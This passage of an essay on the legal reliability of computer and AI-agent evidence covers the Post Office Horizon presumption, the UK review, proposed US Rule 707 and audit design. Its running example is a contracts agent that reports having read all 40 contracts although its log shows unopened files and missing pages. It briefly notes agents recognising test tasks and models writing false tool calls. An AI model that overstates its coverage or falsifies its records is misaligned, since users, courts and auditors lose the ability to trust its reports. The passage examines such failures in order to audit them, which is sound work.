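The courts had relied on a legal presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until 2000, a statute required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. After its repeal, a defendant who disputed Horizon's figures had to supply a reason to doubt them.

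In principle a subpostmaster could have done so, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence of faults. The detailed audit data behind Horizon's figures might have settled the matter, but neither the defendant nor the court saw it. When the Court of Appeal reviewed a group of convictions in 2021, it found in case after case no indication that the Post Office had obtained this data for the prosecution.

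People disagree about how far the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice attributed the injustice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the ministry's review, proposed shifting the burden of proof onto software developers and the prosecution, because the subpostmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption.

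The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody produces the records, though the ministry is right that no rule about burdens can prevent lying. Under the presumption, the Post Office could rely on Horizon's figures without showing that the system was reliable. If the Post Office had had to prove this, the missing audit data would have counted against it.

The review has not yet changed the law. The call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025 (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). In September 2026, the ministry's page still listed it as a closed call for evidence. One open question is what would count as computer evidence. The ministry suggested separating general digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that software has specifically generated.

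An agent's records would fall on both sides of that line. A stored copy of an email to supplier 7 resembles a text message, while the finding that contract 7 lacks a clause is plainly a product of software. The harness's entry that it returned 2 of the 14 pages of contract 26 is harder to classify. However a court classified it, the Horizon case suggests that the other side should receive the original entries, a record of the harness's known faults, and a list of everyone able to change the log.

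### A proposed American rule for AI evidence

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules for federal courts, has been considering AI output that a party presents without an expert. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid those requirements by calling someone who ran the program but knows nothing about how well it works. The contracts user would be such a witness, able to confirm what the agent reported but not whether it reviews contracts reliably.

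Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court, probably doesn't help. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee therefore compares AI to an expert's method, which the party offering the evidence has to show is reliable. That is closer to how people justify trusting an instrument than to some philosophers' view that we may believe a speaker by default.

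Under the May 2026 draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. A draft note lists matters for the court to consider, most of which can easily be rephrased as questions about an agent's log.

| What a court would consider | What it could mean for the contracts report |
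|---|---|
| Whether the inputs were good enough for a valid result | Did the agent receive every page of all 40 contracts? |
| Whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances | Had anyone audited the agent on folders of this size, with contracts of this type? |
| What records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | Does the log preserve the returned text, including text the harness dropped from the prompt? |
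| Whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it | Could a supplier's expert test the same version? |
| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works | Has the supplier seen the agent's instructions and search terms? |

The contracts log would do badly on the first question because it shows nine unopened files and 12 missing pages. A judge could see that the count of three was not based on sufficient facts without deciding how the model works internally.

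The draft rule would probably apply to the agent's statement "three lack the clause" if someone offered it as a legal reading of the contracts. It would be less likely to apply to "I read all 40", because making that claim takes no expertise. Ordinary log entries would usually be admitted under other rules, one of which lets a qualified person certify a computer record instead of testifying about it. According to the draft note, such a certificate covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability. A valid signature on a log also doesn't assure that the log is reliable.

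Under the note, courts would exclude a result in most cases when nobody can explain how the system reached it. But a party could overcome this with an expert's account of the system's training and, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate. A well-designed sampling audit could supply part of that proof. The committee still worries that jurors can't watch a machine under cross-examination, and it suggests instructing them not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

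Federal courts have no such rule yet. Some public commenters on an earlier version saw no problem to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee held back its redraft for further study, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed with that decision in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The prospects may have worsened since. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

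The same committee's working draft on fabricated evidence assigns the burden differently. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition includes text, so it might cover a transcript in which a model had written a false tool call.

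Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, lists eight facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa points out that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself. The rest depend on its history and circumstances. Someone who receives only a printed extract of an agent's log would struggle to find any of them, and would be in much the same position as a subpostmaster.

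### Privacy, cost and independence

The longer a company keeps logs for auditors and courts, the more private data a breach can expose. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying agents on test tasks instead of real ones. However, the test tasks have to resemble the real work, and the agent may recognise them as tests.

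Auditors can also protect privacy by asking for less data. To check a coverage claim, they need the file names or hashes and the number of pages returned, but not the text. Privacy is harder to protect when they have to judge whether the agent understood a contract, because someone then has to read the contract.

The time needed for checking also depends on the claim. If comparing a log with a folder takes one minute, 300 coverage checks take five hours. The same number is enough whether the company receives 5,000 reports or 500,000, so large users spend very little time per report. Checking the agent's reading of the contracts takes far longer. At two working days per 40-contract folder, 59 complete checks would take 118 working days.

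An auditor could instead sample single contracts from many folders. At the same speed, 59 contracts would take about three working days. But the result would be an error rate per contract, and small rates add up over a folder. If the agent misjudges 1% of contracts and the errors are independent, the chance that a 40-contract report contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

A company that wants whole reports to be right therefore needs a much lower error rate per contract than it might expect.

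An individual user can't afford either kind of audit and has to rely on somebody else's. It matters who paid for it, because vendors have an interest in a clean result. Users also learn little from a bare statement that an audit took place. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test Breeze's security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

A customer who holds the logs can audit its own agent without the vendor's permission. If only the vendor has the logs, the auditor should at least choose which jobs to check, because 300 checks that find no false reports are evidence only about those 300 jobs if the vendor selected them. The auditor should also publish how many reports it checked, what it counted as false, and which version of the agent it tested. Under these conditions, an auditor whom the vendor pays can still produce good evidence, especially if a second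 auditor can repeat the work.
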